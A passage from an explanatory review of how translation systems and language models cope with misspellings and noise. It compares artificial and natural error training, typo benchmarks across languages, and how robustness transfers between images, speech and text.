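Training on fully shuffled words gave 90% of the benefit on swapped letters that came from training on swapped letters directly. Training on swapped letters gave only 3% of the corresponding benefit on fully shuffled words. Training on shuffled words either did not help or slightly hurt performance on keyboard errors, and the same was true in reverse. Training on a mixture of the two protected against both, but raised the score on natural errors by only 1.3 points. The same mixture raised that score by 1.6 points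 in German and lowered it by 1.5 in Czech.

Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German natural errors to find out why. About a third followed the sound of the word and another third left out letters, and none of their artificial errors did either. The high score after training on natural errors also needs some caution, because the training and test texts drew on the same list of misspellings. The model may partly have learned the list. (They checked that the substitutions didn't reduce the share of unseen words in the test.)

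They also tried changing the architecture to represent each word by the average of its letters. This discards letter order, so *stop* and *post* get the same representation, and the model scored 34.3 on French whether or not the letters within words were shuffled. But it scored 4.3 on keyboard errors and 12.6 on natural ones.

Correcting the text before translation helped only partly. Google Translate scored 43.3 on clean French text, 16.7 on text with natural errors, and 21.4 on the text with errors after spell-checking. For Czech, spell-checking made the translation slightly worse.

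*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later had more success with artificial errors on the same translation benchmark. It added only artificial errors to the training text, tested on natural errors, and found a significant improvement where the test text had many misspellings. The artificial errors included deleted and inserted letters as well as swaps and substitutions. Belinkov and Bisk had left out deletions, so the better result may come from a closer match to natural errors rather than from a model that generalises further. Either way, a developer could use the method without first collecting real misspellings.

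### Typing errors in prompts

Large language models lose accuracy when a prompt contains misspellings, even though the web text they train on is full of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generated typing errors from the keyboard layouts of different languages. The errors consistently lowered performance, most of all on reasoning and on tasks where the model writes its own answer. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and adding more worked examples to the prompt didn't help.

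Keyboard slips are only one source of text errors. People usually write Japanese by typing how a word sounds and picking the characters from a list, so a typical mistake is a correctly written word with the wrong meaning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests models on such mistakes and notes that most earlier work concentrated on English. It also describes READIN, a Chinese benchmark that includes speech-recognition errors, which are often real words too. Random letter changes would rarely produce either kind of error.

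### Transfer in images, speech and text

As with images, training on one kind of noise or spelling error helps with another when the two affect the input similarly, whatever their names. Railway stations and subways, for example, produce noise with similar spectra. Keyboard errors and swapped letters are both typing mistakes, but training on one did not help with the other. The text experiments show most clearly that training on a harsher corruption can help with a milder one without the reverse being true.

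The size of the transfer isn't comparable across the three tests because AURORA-2 has eleven possible words, ImageNet has a thousand classes, and a translation can be partly right. The tests also differ in how similar the new corruptions are to the old ones, and AURORA-2's are unusually similar.

Text also differs from images in that a small edit can change the correct answer. One typo can turn "15 mg" into "16 mg" or "now" into "not", whereas slight blur doesn't turn a dog into a cat. If a test keeps the original answer, it marks a correct reading of the new text as wrong. Training with a consistency loss on such pairs would also teach a model to ignore the difference between two doses. Developers can exclude numbers and edits that produce another real word, but this removes some of the errors that matter most to users. The best response to those errors may be to ask what the user meant,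 which a test with a single accepted answer would mark as wrong.
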